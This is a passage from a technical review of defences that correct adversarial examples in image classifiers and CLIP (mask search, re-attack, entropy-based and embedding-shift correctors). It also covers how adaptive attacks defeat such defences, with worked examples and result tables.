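$$\min_{0\le m\le 1}\ F_l\big(m\odot x' + (1-m)\odot b\big), \qquad R(x') = m\odot x' + (1-m)\odot b,$$

where $b$ is a blurred copy of $x'$ and $R(x')$ is the image that goes back to the classifier.

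Without a size penalty, nothing in the objective discourages blurring the whole image, which restored only 11% to 32% of the ImageNet labels in Kao and colleagues' own tests. The number of steps therefore matters a great deal, because too few leave the false label in place and too many destroy the features the classifier needs to recover the original label. Kao and colleagues stop the search once the false label's probability has fallen by a set amount, which they don't report. Because iGOS starts with the mask at 1 everywhere, stopping early leaves much of the image unchanged. The stopping rule therefore largely replaces the size penalty, but the method has no substitute for the smoothness penalty.

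This is a sensible trade-off for a corrector, which has to restore a label but not explain it. But it makes the result harder to attribute to the explanation. Judging by Qi and colleagues' test, an unpenalised mask may lower the false label's score without removing what supported that label.

Qi and colleagues also ran iGOS on adversarial images but, unlike Kao and colleagues, stated that they were not offering it as a defence. On clean photographs, restoring a small share of the pixels was often enough for a confident correct label. On the attacked versions, they had to restore almost the entire image before the network gave the false label. The false label therefore seems to depend on changes spread over the whole image, which is a problem for a corrector that looks for a single responsible region. The spread may still help correction, since disturbing any sizeable part of the pattern could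 be enough to break it. Qi and colleagues also warn that methods like theirs usually work poorly when the network's prediction is wrong, which is always the case for adversarial examples.

Kao and colleagues tested a version that compresses the image as a JPEG before the search. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can remove some of the attacker's high-frequency noise.

### A mask worked by hand

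The three-pixel classifier from earlier, with weights 4, −2 and 2, gives the attacked stop sign $(0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.9)$ a score of +0.2 and so labels it "speed limit". Averaging each pixel with its immediate neighbours gives the blurred copy $(0.3,\ 0.5,\ 0.65)$.

In a linear model, iGOS's averaged gradient points the same way as the ordinary one. The ordinary gradient for each pixel is its weight times the difference between its attacked and blurred values. For the three pixels, these gradients are −0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. A positive gradient means that blurring the pixel lowers the score. The mask starts at $(1, 1, 1)$, and each step subtracts half the gradient. The first value would rise above 1, so clipping keeps it at 1. The other two fall by 0.1 and 0.25 at each step. After one step the score is 0.055 and the classifier still answers "speed limit". After two steps the score is −0.09 and it answers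 "stop".

| Pixel | Original | Attacked | Blurred copy | Mask after two steps | Corrected image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.775 |

The correction restores the original label but leaves most of the attack in place. Pixel 1 accounted for half of the attack's effect, but the mask leaves it as the attacker set it because blurring would brighten it further. Most of the correction comes from pixel 3, which ends up slightly darker than it was in the original image.

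The size penalty would change the outcome. With $\lambda_1 = 0.3$, blurring pixel 2 adds more to the penalty than it removes from the rest of the objective, so the search changes only pixel 3. With $\lambda_1 = 0.6$, the search changes nothing and the false label stays, which is an extreme case of the "too small" region that Kao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### The tests and their results

Kao and colleagues used three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and fifteen classes from ImageNet. Small convolutional networks classified the first two, with 99.5% and 82.6% accuracy on clean test images. A ResNet classified the ImageNet pictures with 81.0% accuracy. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and PGD, each in an $L_2$ and an $L_\infty$ version, and CW in $L_2$. That makes seven settings, not the eight stated in the text.

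The four baselines are a denoising autoencoder (a network that learns to rebuild clean images from noisy ones), JPEG compression alone, Gaussian blur over the whole image, and deletion of random pixels anywhere in the image. None of them uses an attribution map. The tables give correction rates as percentages.

MNIST:

| Method | FGSM $L_2$ | FGSM $L_\infty$ | BIM $L_2$ | BIM $L_\infty$ | PGD $L_2$ | PGD $L_\infty$ | CW $L_2$ |
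|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 58.1 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 58.1 | 73.4 | 55.2 | 62.1 |
| JPEG alone | 5.5 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 9.5 | 13.1 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Blur everywhere | 46.7 | 38.9 | 61.6 | 45.9 | 60.4 | 43.3 | 38.9 |
| Random deletion | 39 | 28 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM, blur | 25.4 | 31.5 | 43.0 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 35.8 | 34.4 |
| Grad-CAM, blur | 25.4 | 27.8 | 40.4 | 35.1 | 40.0 | 31.3 | 32.8 |
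| Integrated Grad-CAM, deletion | 30.5 | 31.5 | 28.1 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 29.9 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM, deletion | 28.8 | 29.6 | 27.1 | 40.5 | 23.2 | 32.8 | 34.4 |
| Mask | 90.0 | 85.2 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 89.6 | 96.9 |
| Mask after JPEG | 88.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 93.7 | 91.0 | 97.2 |

CIFAR-10:

| Method | FGSM $L_2$ | FGSM $L_\infty$ | BIM $L_2$ | BIM $L_\infty$ | PGD $L_2$ | PGD $L_\infty$ | CW $L_2$ |
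|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 29.3 | 45.5 | 44.6 | 61.7 | 58.2 | 62.4 | 73.1 |
| JPEG alone | 4.4 | 9.3 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 7.4 | 40.4 |
| Blur everywhere | 22.2 | 27.9 | 27.1 | 32.2 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 27.7 |
| Random deletion | 21 | 19 | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM, blur | 26.7 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Grad-CAM, blur | 22.2 | 32.6 | 27.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 | 35.2 | 57.4 |
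| Integrated Grad-CAM, deletion | 20.0 | 20.9 | 18.6 | 28.8 | 20.3 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| Grad-CAM, deletion | 20.0 | 27.9 | 13.6 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 22.2 | 25.5 |
| Mask | 47.0 | 58.1 | 61.6 | 71.2 | 69.5 | 77.8 | 87.2 |
| Mask after JPEG | 42.2 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 72.9 | 66.1 | 77.8 | 93.6 |

ImageNet, fifteen classes:

| Method | FGSM $L_2$ | FGSM $L_\infty$ | BIM $L_2$ | BIM $L_\infty$ | PGD $L_2$ | PGD $L_\infty$ | CW $L_2$ |
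|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 65.3 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| JPEG alone | 58.3 | 34.6 | 32.1 | 41.4 | 25.9 | 35.7 | 86.9 |
| Blur everywhere | 20.8 | 15.4 | 32.1 | 20.7 | 11.1 | 28.6 | 17.4 |
| Random deletion | 33 | 18 | 37 | 31 | 26 | 23 | 40 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM, blur | 75.0 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 44.4 | 53.6 | 69.6 |
| Grad-CAM, blur | 75.0 | 42.3 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 60.9 |
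| Integrated Grad-CAM, deletion | 45.8 | 19.2 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 17.9 | 43.5 |
| Grad-CAM, deletion | 37.5 | 19.2 | 42.9 | 31.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 39.1 |
| Mask | 66.7 | 50.0 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 70.3 | 57.1 | 87.0 |
| Mask after JPEG | 83.0 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 92.9 | 95.0 |

Even without JPEG, the mask corrector beats the best baseline on both datasets of small images, by 18 to 35 points on MNIST and by 10 to 18 points on CIFAR-10. Its correction rates aren't comparable with the 41% that Fong and Vedaldi's masks reached, because their classifier had 1,000 labels and Kao and colleagues' classifiers had 10 or 15.

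JPEG compression helps mainly on ImageNet, where it raises the mask corrector's average over the seven attacks from 68% to 90%. The average barely changes on MNIST and drops slightly on CIFAR-10, with lower rates on four attacks. This is probably because JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. One block covers a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image, so the fine detail that compression discards may be part of the object.

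Kao and colleagues didn't test JPEG compression in front of the autoencoder or any other baseline. The 90% is therefore a result for the combination, and it is unclear how well compression would have worked with a method that uses no explanation.

### Comparing the claims with the tables

Kao and colleagues write that the mask corrector has the highest success rate under every attack. With JPEG, it beats every baseline and every Grad-CAM version in all 21 settings, but without JPEG it loses on four of the seven ImageNet attacks. The autoencoder is ahead on FGSM $L_\infty$ and both versions of PGD, though by only 0.2 points on PGD $L_2$, and blurring the Grad-CAM region is ahead on both versions of FGSM. On CW, the mask corrector's 87.0% and plain JPEG compression's 86.9% are probably a tie at 20 images out of 23, since most of the ImageNet rates match whole-number counts out of fewer than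 thirty.

The Grad-CAM corrector did poorly, as Kao and colleagues acknowledge. Even the best of its four versions beat the best baseline in only one setting, FGSM $L_2$ on ImageNet. Comparing the same operation with and without a map is more informative. On ImageNet, blurring only the Integrated Grad-CAM region restored 44% to 75% of labels, far more than blurring the whole image. That could be because the map marked the right region, or because most of the image stayed sharp. Blurring a random region of the same size would have distinguished between these explanations, but Kao and colleagues didn't test this. On MNIST, blurring the whole image worked better against every attack.

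Limiting deletion to the Integrated Grad-CAM region made little difference. In 16 of the 21 settings, the rate was within the range that Kao and colleagues report for random deletion over the whole image. They also conclude that Integrated Grad-CAM interprets images better than plain Grad-CAM. With blurring, Integrated Grad-CAM did at least as well on MNIST and ImageNet, but plain Grad-CAM did better on four of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, including CW, where it led by 13 points.

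Kao and colleagues mainly attribute the weak results to each image having its own best settings. They varied the intensity threshold and the percentage of pixels replaced, and plotted how often individual images recovered their label. For most images, some combination worked with high probability, but the combinations that worked for one image often failed for another. The only pattern they found was that the best settings were related to the image's original class. This is little help to a defender, who would need to know the original label to choose the settings that recover it. They add that Grad-CAM is also likely to highlight the wrong area on CIFAR-10.

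The mask corrector largely avoids this difficulty, which may be why it does so much better. Its search adjusts the amount of blur at each pixel of each image and stops based on the false label's probability, which the defender can always read. If that is why it does better, part of its advantage comes from choosing the right amount of change for each image, however well it finds altered pixels.

Kao and colleagues wrongly describe their paper as the first to use XAI methods to correct adversarial inputs. Fong and Vedaldi had done so with masks in 2017 and Wang and colleagues with gradient maps in 2020, and Kao and colleagues cite neither. It is more plausible that they were the first to use iGOS for this. Morimoto and colleagues instead credit them with being the first to concentrate on what a system should do after its detector has flagged an attack.

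Kao and colleagues give no figures for two other claims. They expect the method to resist unknown attacks because it did well on adversarial examples transferred from elsewhere, but they report no results from that experiment. They also motivate the work with self-driving cars, which need fast corrections, but they don't say how long either corrector takes. Their search may be faster than the original iGOS because it drops the penalties and stops early, but six seconds per image would be far too slow for a self-driving car.

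Kao and colleagues said they planned to release their code, model and data. When Morimoto and colleagues compared their method with the mask corrector, they couldn't reproduce the exact conditions because the test images and the classifiers' weights were undisclosed. They instead used the better of the published rates for the two mask versions for each attack. Their CIFAR-10 figures for Kao and colleagues' method therefore mix results with and without JPEG, and are slightly better than either version achieved alone.

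## The case for correcting without an explanation: attack the input again

The correctors described so far find the part of an image that supports the false label and then change it. Re-attack skips the first step. Because most adversarial examples lie just past the decision boundary, Morimoto and colleagues expect a small push away from the false label to restore the original one. Some detectors already relied on this fragility by attacking each incoming image and flagging those whose label changes unusually easily. Re-attack goes further by using the new label as the answer.

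If re-attack works, it saves the defender a lot of work, because it needs the classifier's gradients but no attribution map, no training and almost no tuning. The same procedure runs on both images and sound recordings.

### Why a second push should restore the label

Suppose a classifier has two labels and a linear score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$. It answers "stop" if the score is negative and "speed limit" if it is positive. The shortest way from a stop sign $x$ to the boundary runs along $w$, so the smallest successful perturbation is

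$$\delta^* = (1+\eta)\,\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

where $\eta$ is a small overshoot that carries the image across. The attacked image $x' = x + \delta^*$ then scores $\eta\,|f(x)|$, which is barely positive. The defender has only $x'$, but can compute the loss for the false label, $L = \log(1+e^{-f(x')})$, and its gradient:

$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{f(x')}}\,w.$$

This points in the opposite direction to $\delta^*$. Raising the false label's loss therefore moves the image back along the attack's path, and it reaches the boundary after $\eta/(1+\eta)$ of the distance the attack moved it. With DeepFool's 2% overshoot, that is just under 2%.

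Morimoto and colleagues make the same argument for real networks, and it depends on four assumptions:

- The attack found nearly the smallest perturbation that works, so the example lies just over the boundary.
- Every label except the original and the false one has a low score near the example, which leaves effectively two labels.
- The whole model behaves as if it were linear.
- The loss is binary cross-entropy with no extra penalty term, which could tilt the gradient.

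The argument relies mainly on there being only two labels, because then any push that lowers $f$ far enough restores the original label, however far and in whatever direction the attack moved the input. Closeness matters in real networks, which have more labels and curved boundaries, because a short push is less likely to run into a third label or a bend. The push doesn't have to follow an exact direction, as long as it leads into the original label's region.

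### The procedure, with an example

The FGSM version of re-attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the false label's loss at the attacked image, once.
2. Shift every pixel by 0.001 in the direction given by the gradient's sign.
3. Classify the result. If the label has changed, return the new label.
4. Otherwise, shift every pixel by another 0.001 in the same direction and classify again, up to 1,000 times.

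The loop condition in the published pseudocode is misprinted, but the text makes clear that the search should stop when the label changes.

The BIM version recomputes the gradient after each step and keeps every pixel within 0.3 of the attacked image. The DeepFool version moves the image toward the nearest boundary, so it relies on the nearest other label being the original. FGSM and BIM make the false label less probable, and whichever label replaces it becomes the corrected label.

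Take an image with two pixels and the score $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 3.5$. The original image $(0.3,\ 0.4)$ scores −1, so the classifier answers "stop". The smallest attack with a 2% overshoot adds $(0.1224,\ 0.1632)$, which raises the score to 0.02 and changes the answer to "speed limit". The false label's loss has a gradient of about $(-1.49,\ -1.98)$, so the FGSM re-attack darkens both pixels equally:

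| Step | Image | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4224, 0.5632) | 0.020 | speed limit |
| 1 | (0.4214, 0.5622) | 0.013 | speed limit |
| 2 | (0.4204, 0.5612) | 0.006 | speed limit |
| 3 | (0.4194, 0.5602) | −0.001 | stop |

The attack moved the image by 0.204 in $L_2$, and the re-attack moved it by 0.004. The re-attack restored the correct label but left about 98% of the perturbation in place, so it doesn't recover the original picture. If the attacker had gone twice as far, the re-attack would have needed 149 steps. If the model had a third label whose region lay along the way, the search would have stopped there and returned another wrong label.

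### How often it worked

Morimoto and colleagues tested re-attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against seven untargeted attacks, with 1,000 successful examples for each combination. These are the correction rates for the FGSM re-attack, in per cent:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9 | 99.2 | 92.6 |
| BIM | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| DeepFool | 97.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
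| CW | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| JSMA | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| LocalSearch | 93.8 | 91.1 | 98.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

The choice of re-attack hardly mattered. The BIM and DeepFool versions came within one percentage point of these rates in every case but one, and none of the 63 results was below 91%. The exception was DeepFool against its own examples on MNIST, where it restored 94.4%, compared with 97.8% for the other two re-attacks, so an attack isn't necessarily the best at correcting its own examples.

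The pushes were mostly tiny. This table compares the average $L_2$ size of each attack with that of the DeepFool re-attack:

| Attack | MNIST, attack | MNIST, re-attack | ImageNet, attack | ImageNet, re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.344 | 0.1107 | 1.184 | 0.0044 |
| BIM | 2.487 | 0.0137 | 0.235 | 0.0008 |
| DeepFool | 1.801 | 0.3174 | 0.145 | 0.0004 |
| CW | 1.398 | 0.0010 | 0.154 | 0.0046 |
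| JSMA | 2.964 | 0.1138 | 1.243 | 0.0009 |
| LocalSearch | 7.147 | 0.1694 | 6.369 | 0.0014 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.591 | 0.0076 | 23.074 | 0.0001 |

On ImageNet, the re-attack was at most 3% as large as the original attack. DeepFool on MNIST is again the exception at 18%, far more than expected from its 2% overshoot. A few examples that landed well past the boundary could explain this average, and they would also help explain the lower correction rate.

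The FGSM re-attack's sizes on ImageNet were larger, but nearly all were close to 0.0194, the size of a shift of 0.00005 in each of the image's 150,528 colour values. The software evidently used a finer search step than the stated 0.001, and most images seem to have changed label at the smallest shift it tried.

### When the push reverses the attack

The derivation predicts that the re-attack will point back along the attack. Morimoto and colleagues checked this with the cosine similarity between the reversed attack and the re-attack:

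$$\frac{(-\delta)\cdot\delta'}{\|\delta\|\,\|\delta'\|},$$

where $\delta'$ is the re-attack's perturbation. A value of 1 means an exact reversal and 0 means that the two are perpendicular. Two random directions would typically differ from 0 by about 0.04 on MNIST, 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 on ImageNet. The averages for the DeepFool re-attack were:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
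| FGSM | 0.266 | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| BIM | 0.503 | 0.585 | 0.500 |
| DeepFool | 0.438 | 0.778 | 0.780 |
| CW | 0.887 | 0.978 | 0.842 |
| JSMA | 0.490 | 0.149 | 0.029 |
| LocalSearch | 0.117 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.827 | 0.342 | 0.011 |

CW fits the derivation best, as expected of an attack that minimises $L_2$ distance. But for LocalSearch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the re-attack was no closer to a reversal than a random direction, yet it restored 91% and 99% of the labels respectively. For HopSkipJump on ImageNet, it restored 99.7% with a cosine of 0.011. In these cases the re-attack leaves the original perturbation in place and crosses the boundary at a different point.

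Morimoto and colleagues suggest that such examples sit where the false label's region bulges into the original label's. In another test that supports this, they adapted a defence for text classifiers to add random noise of a fixed $L_2$ size to each of 25 copies of an image and take a majority vote on the label. Near a flat boundary, noise should bring back the original label only about half the time. On ImageNet, with noise of size 1, the vote restored the original label for 98.8% of BIM examples and 97.3% of DeepFool examples, so most directions must have led back to it.

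Random noise was much less dependable than the gradient. On CIFAR-10, it restored 57% to 82% of white-box examples at size 1 but only about 15% at size 10, and it never restored more than 42% of LocalSearch examples on any dataset. By contrast, varying the FGSM re-attack's maximum shift between 0.01 and 10 on CIFAR-10 made almost no difference. Only a limit of 0.001 hurt it substantially, cutting the LocalSearch rate to 76%.

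### What the tests favour

These correction rates are very high, but the attacks suited the method. Foolbox's default settings left most examples near the boundary, as the small pushes confirm. The attacks were also untargeted, so they stopped at the first wrong label, which usually leaves the original label's region adjacent. A targeted attack may cross several regions to reach its target label.

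Many harsher robustness tests let PGD use its whole permitted range. The classifier then becomes confident in the false label, and re-attack must change the input more to restore the correct one. Results at Foolbox's defaults are therefore weak evidence of how well re-attack would correct such examples.

Morimoto and colleagues report no running times. The FGSM version computes one gradient and then runs one classification per step, so it should be fast when the decision boundary is close and slower when it isn't.

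### Correcting confident mistakes

Other correctors that use no attribution map rely on a signal that remains even when the attack has pushed the image well past the decision boundary. In 2021, Chengzhi Mao and colleagues proposed one such corrector, the reverse attack. As Morimoto and colleagues describe it, the defender adds a new perturbation that lowers a contrastive loss, which is small when altered copies of the same image produce similar features. This correction needs no label, but it requires gradients for each image and noticeably reduces accuracy on clean images.

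*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier's confidence, measured by entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is low when one label has nearly all the probability. When entropy is low on a clean image, the classifier is usually right. On adversarial examples, it is often wrong even when entropy is very low, and stronger attacks tend to lower entropy further. Some weaker attacks fit this pattern less closely, including DeepFool, whose examples are well suited to re-attack.

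Their method, REAL, is an add-on to an earlier defence called SOAP. SOAP trains the classifier together with a second task, such as giving the same answer for an image and a rotated copy. Adversarial examples do badly on the second task, so SOAP adjusts the image to lower that task's loss, $L_{\text{aux}}$. REAL adds entropy and alternates between two adjustments:

$$\min\ L_{\text{aux}} - \beta_1 H \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \min\ L_{\text{aux}} + \beta_2 H.$$

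The first makes the classifier less sure of the false label, which moves the image back towards the boundary. The second makes the classifier confident again. The weight $\beta_1$ is larger when entropy is low and $\beta_2$ is larger when entropy is high, so the first has a stronger effect when the classifier is confident in its mistake. The process can stop when both the entropy and $L_{\text{aux}}$ look like those of a clean image, or when $L_{\text{aux}}$ does and the label has changed.

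Entropy alone doesn't determine which label the classifier becomes confident in, so the second task has to move the image to the correct side of the decision boundary. This may be why the gains are moderate. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, REAL raised accuracy against the worst of seven attacks from 51.0% with SOAP alone to 58.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.1% to 78.8%. With a larger network, accuracy rose five points under attack and fell only one point on clean images. These figures cover all test images and attacks with much larger budgets, so they aren't comparable with re-attack's correction rates. Each round takes two gradient steps per image, and a defender can't add REAL to an existing classifier without training it on the second task.

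### Moving the embedding instead of the pixels

The newest correctors protect CLIP, a model that maps images and text to lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. Retraining such a large model to resist attacks takes a lot of computation, so these methods correct only the image's embedding, without changing the model or the pixels.

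They rely on a difference in how embeddings respond to small changes. If a defender rotates a clean image, compresses it or adds noise, its embedding scatters in various directions. An adversarial example's embedding mostly moves in one direction, because each change partly disrupts the perturbation. If $f$ is the image's embedding and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are those of the altered copies, the correction is

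$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - f), \qquad f^* = f + \alpha\,\bar d.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the result is simply the average of the copies. A larger $\alpha$ continues past the average in the same direction.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) uses five copies, one flipped and four rotated, with $\alpha = 7$. It corrects the embedding only if the five shifts point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity to their mean above 0.85. The printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would push the embedding away from the copies. This is presumably a slip, since the paper's argument requires moving it toward them.

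Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, make 31 copies of the image by cropping, compressing, blurring and adding noise, and keep the 16 with the lowest entropy. If the shifts agree, their directional-bias defence (DBD) goes past their average, using $\alpha = 2.5$. Otherwise it uses the average. Across fifteen datasets and three attack settings, accuracy under attack was 34.8% with $\alpha = 1$ and 92.1% with $\alpha = 2.5$. The estimated direction was also close to that of the clean image's embedding, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

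*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the correction to each image, because a correction that suits a weak attack is too small for a strong one. It adds weak and then stronger noise to the image and measures how much further the embedding moves the second time. The larger the relative increase, the more noise it adds to the ten copies that set the direction of the correction, and the further the correction moves the embedding. It also checks how much the label probabilities change under mild alterations, which helps it avoid correcting clean images.

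The table shows average results for the same version of CLIP under PGD with a budget of 4/255. Each paper used its own selection of datasets. Without a defence, accuracy under attack was close to zero in all three papers.

| Method | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 80.9% | 60.2% | 62.6% | 18 ms |
| DBD | 91.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 25 ms |
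| ReACT-CLIP | 61.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 14 passes through the image encoder |

None of the three needs gradients. CLIP alone took about 4 ms per image in Su and Balogh's timings. ReACT-CLIP's main advantage is at larger budgets. At 16/255 it kept 59.8%, while an otherwise similar corrector with fixed settings fell to 10.6%.

### Why accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy

ATAC and DBD appear to make CLIP better at recognising attacked images than clean ones. This is because the attacker in both sets of tests pushes every image away from its true label, including images that CLIP had already got wrong. The perturbation then contains information about the true label, and a corrector that reverses it can produce a right answer that CLIP never gave. Liu and colleagues found that DBD gave the true label for 85% to 96% of the attacked images that CLIP had originally misclassified. They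 present this as genuine error correction, but a real attacker would have no reason to attack those images.

Malik and colleagues call the effect label leakage and measured it on two earlier correctors of the same type. When they applied the correction directly to misclassified images, almost none changed to the true label, but tens of thousands did when they attacked the same images first. In their own tests they attack only images that CLIP classifies correctly, which is why ReACT-CLIP's figure looks so much lower. CLIP starts at 66.5%, so an accuracy of 61.0% means the correction restored the true label for roughly nine in ten attacked images.

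DBD also does well in a fairer test, in which Liu and colleagues had the attacker push images away from CLIP's own answers instead of the true labels. Accuracy on six datasets was 66.8%, compared with 67.5% on clean images, which suggests that DBD restored nearly every original label.

ATAC depends more on how the attacker behaves. Su and Balogh stopped PGD as soon as the label changed, and ATAC's accuracy on six datasets fell from 81% to 54%. With targeted attacks it fell to 35%. Stopping early should make an example easier for re-attack to correct, because it leaves the image near the decision boundary, but it makes the shift that ATAC relies on smaller and less consistent. A defender who doesn't know when the attacker stopped can't be sure which kind of corrector to use.

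An attacker who knows about the correction can do much more damage. When Su and Balogh tailored an attack to ATAC, ATAC's accuracy fell to 7% on six datasets. A similar attack by Liu and colleagues cut DBD's accuracy on one dataset of everyday objects from 99% to 1.3%.

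## The case for judging every correction against an attacker who knows of it

Security researchers had long expected results like the collapse of ATAC and DBD under tailored attacks. Their objection to the correction rate is that experimenters make the adversarial examples before the corrector runs, so the attack can't respond to it. A real attacker can choose the perturbation with the whole defence in view and needs only one that leaves the final answer wrong. With answer$(x)$ again standing for the whole pipeline's output, the figure that matters for security is

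$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}(x_i+\delta)=C(x_i)\big].$$

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if no permitted perturbation defeats the defence. Nobody can try every perturbation, so any experiment gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack ignores the corrector, that bound may be far above the true value.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that security against attackers unaware of the defence is not useful. Carlini and Wagner had defined such attackers only to show that some defences fail even against them. Athalye and Carlini argue that a serious attacker would at least suspect a defence, even without knowing what the system runs. In their experience, defences that fail when the attacker knows everything also tend to fail when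 the details are secret.

### Why a missing gradient is not protection

Prakash and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that attackers easily get round a differentiable defence by computing gradients through it, so they made Pixel Deflection non-differentiable.

The three-pixel classifier shows why this doesn't help much. Suppose the defender rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. But rounding leaves the attacked stop sign $(0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.9)$ unchanged, and the classifier still labels it "speed limit". An attacker who computes the gradient as if there were no rounding finds the same image again. This often works on real defences too, because a cleaning step should return nearly the picture it received, and treating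 it as if it did nothing is therefore a good approximation.

Randomness can similarly make an attack look weaker than it is. If a defence makes new random choices on every run, a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next. An attacker can average the gradient over many runs to get a direction that works on most of them.

Prakash and colleagues reported correction rates of 77% to 98% for the full Pixel Deflection method. Athalye and Carlini then approximated its replacement step and cut its accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, changing no pixel by more than 4/255. They could also choose the false label in advance, with a 97% success rate. They counted an attack as successful if it produced that label in nine runs out of ten.

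By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test of some kind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen such defences from leading machine-learning conferences and defeated all of them with known techniques. They blamed the designers' testing, since many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

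One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the network's scores jump so much that gradients are useless. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version also trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points at each step of their attack and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%, so adding the defence had undone the benefit of the training.

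The defense in The Odds are Odd adds noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's scores shift too much. Its reported detection rate was 71.4%, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0%. Standard attacks produce images that are either unusually close to the decision boundary, as with CW, or mislabeled with unusually high confidence, as with PGD. Tramèr and colleagues instead gave the attacked image scores like those of an ordinary clean image from another class.

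Re-attack relies on the first of those peculiarities, and so does the detector that Morimoto and colleagues paired with it, which also works by re-attacking the image. An adversarial example that lay as far from the boundary as a clean image would probably get past the detector. If something else flagged it, re-attack would have to push it a long way and could easily reach a third label before the correct one. Nobody appears to have tested re-attack on such examples. Tramèr and colleagues expected their method to work less well on classifiers trained on adversarial examples.

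### Correctors that search for a repair

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that run an iterative computation for every input. Seven alter the image before classifying it, so they are correctors without a detector. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and, in the last column, running time relative to the classifier alone.

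| What the defence does to the image | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-attacks it, raising the loss for all labels | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Reverse attack with a contrastive loss | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| SOAP | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Pushes it towards its current label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Lowers a detector's suspicion of it | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
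| Takes one step on a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Adds noise, then removes it in steps | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Three of the seven methods made the classifier worse. One of them, the counter-attack, is the method in the table most similar to re-attack, though it is applied to every image and doesn't stop when the label changes.

The defence that pushes an image towards its current label is the clearest case of a false gain. It can only make the classifier more confident in the answer it already gives, so apart from rounding errors it can't correct anything. It still appeared to add over twelve points, because extreme confidence flattens the loss that most attacks follow. An attack that uses only the final label got the same 66.6% with and without the defence.

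Long searches also make a defence harder to test, because gradients can vanish or explode over many steps, and a defence that takes hundreds of times as long to run tempts the tester to stop the attack early. In SOAP's original results, single-step FGSM often did more damage than PGD, which should be at least as strong, a sign that the test might be unreliable. When Croce and colleagues used the gradients from SOAP's intermediate images as well as from its final one, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. REAL builds on SOAP, so its seven-point gain may also depend on accuracy that a better attack would remove.

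Some of the reported figures were also too high because the defence was often given clean images. AutoAttack returns the clean image whenever it fails to fool the classifier it is attacking, and testers had run it on the classifier without the defence, then passed the results to the defence.

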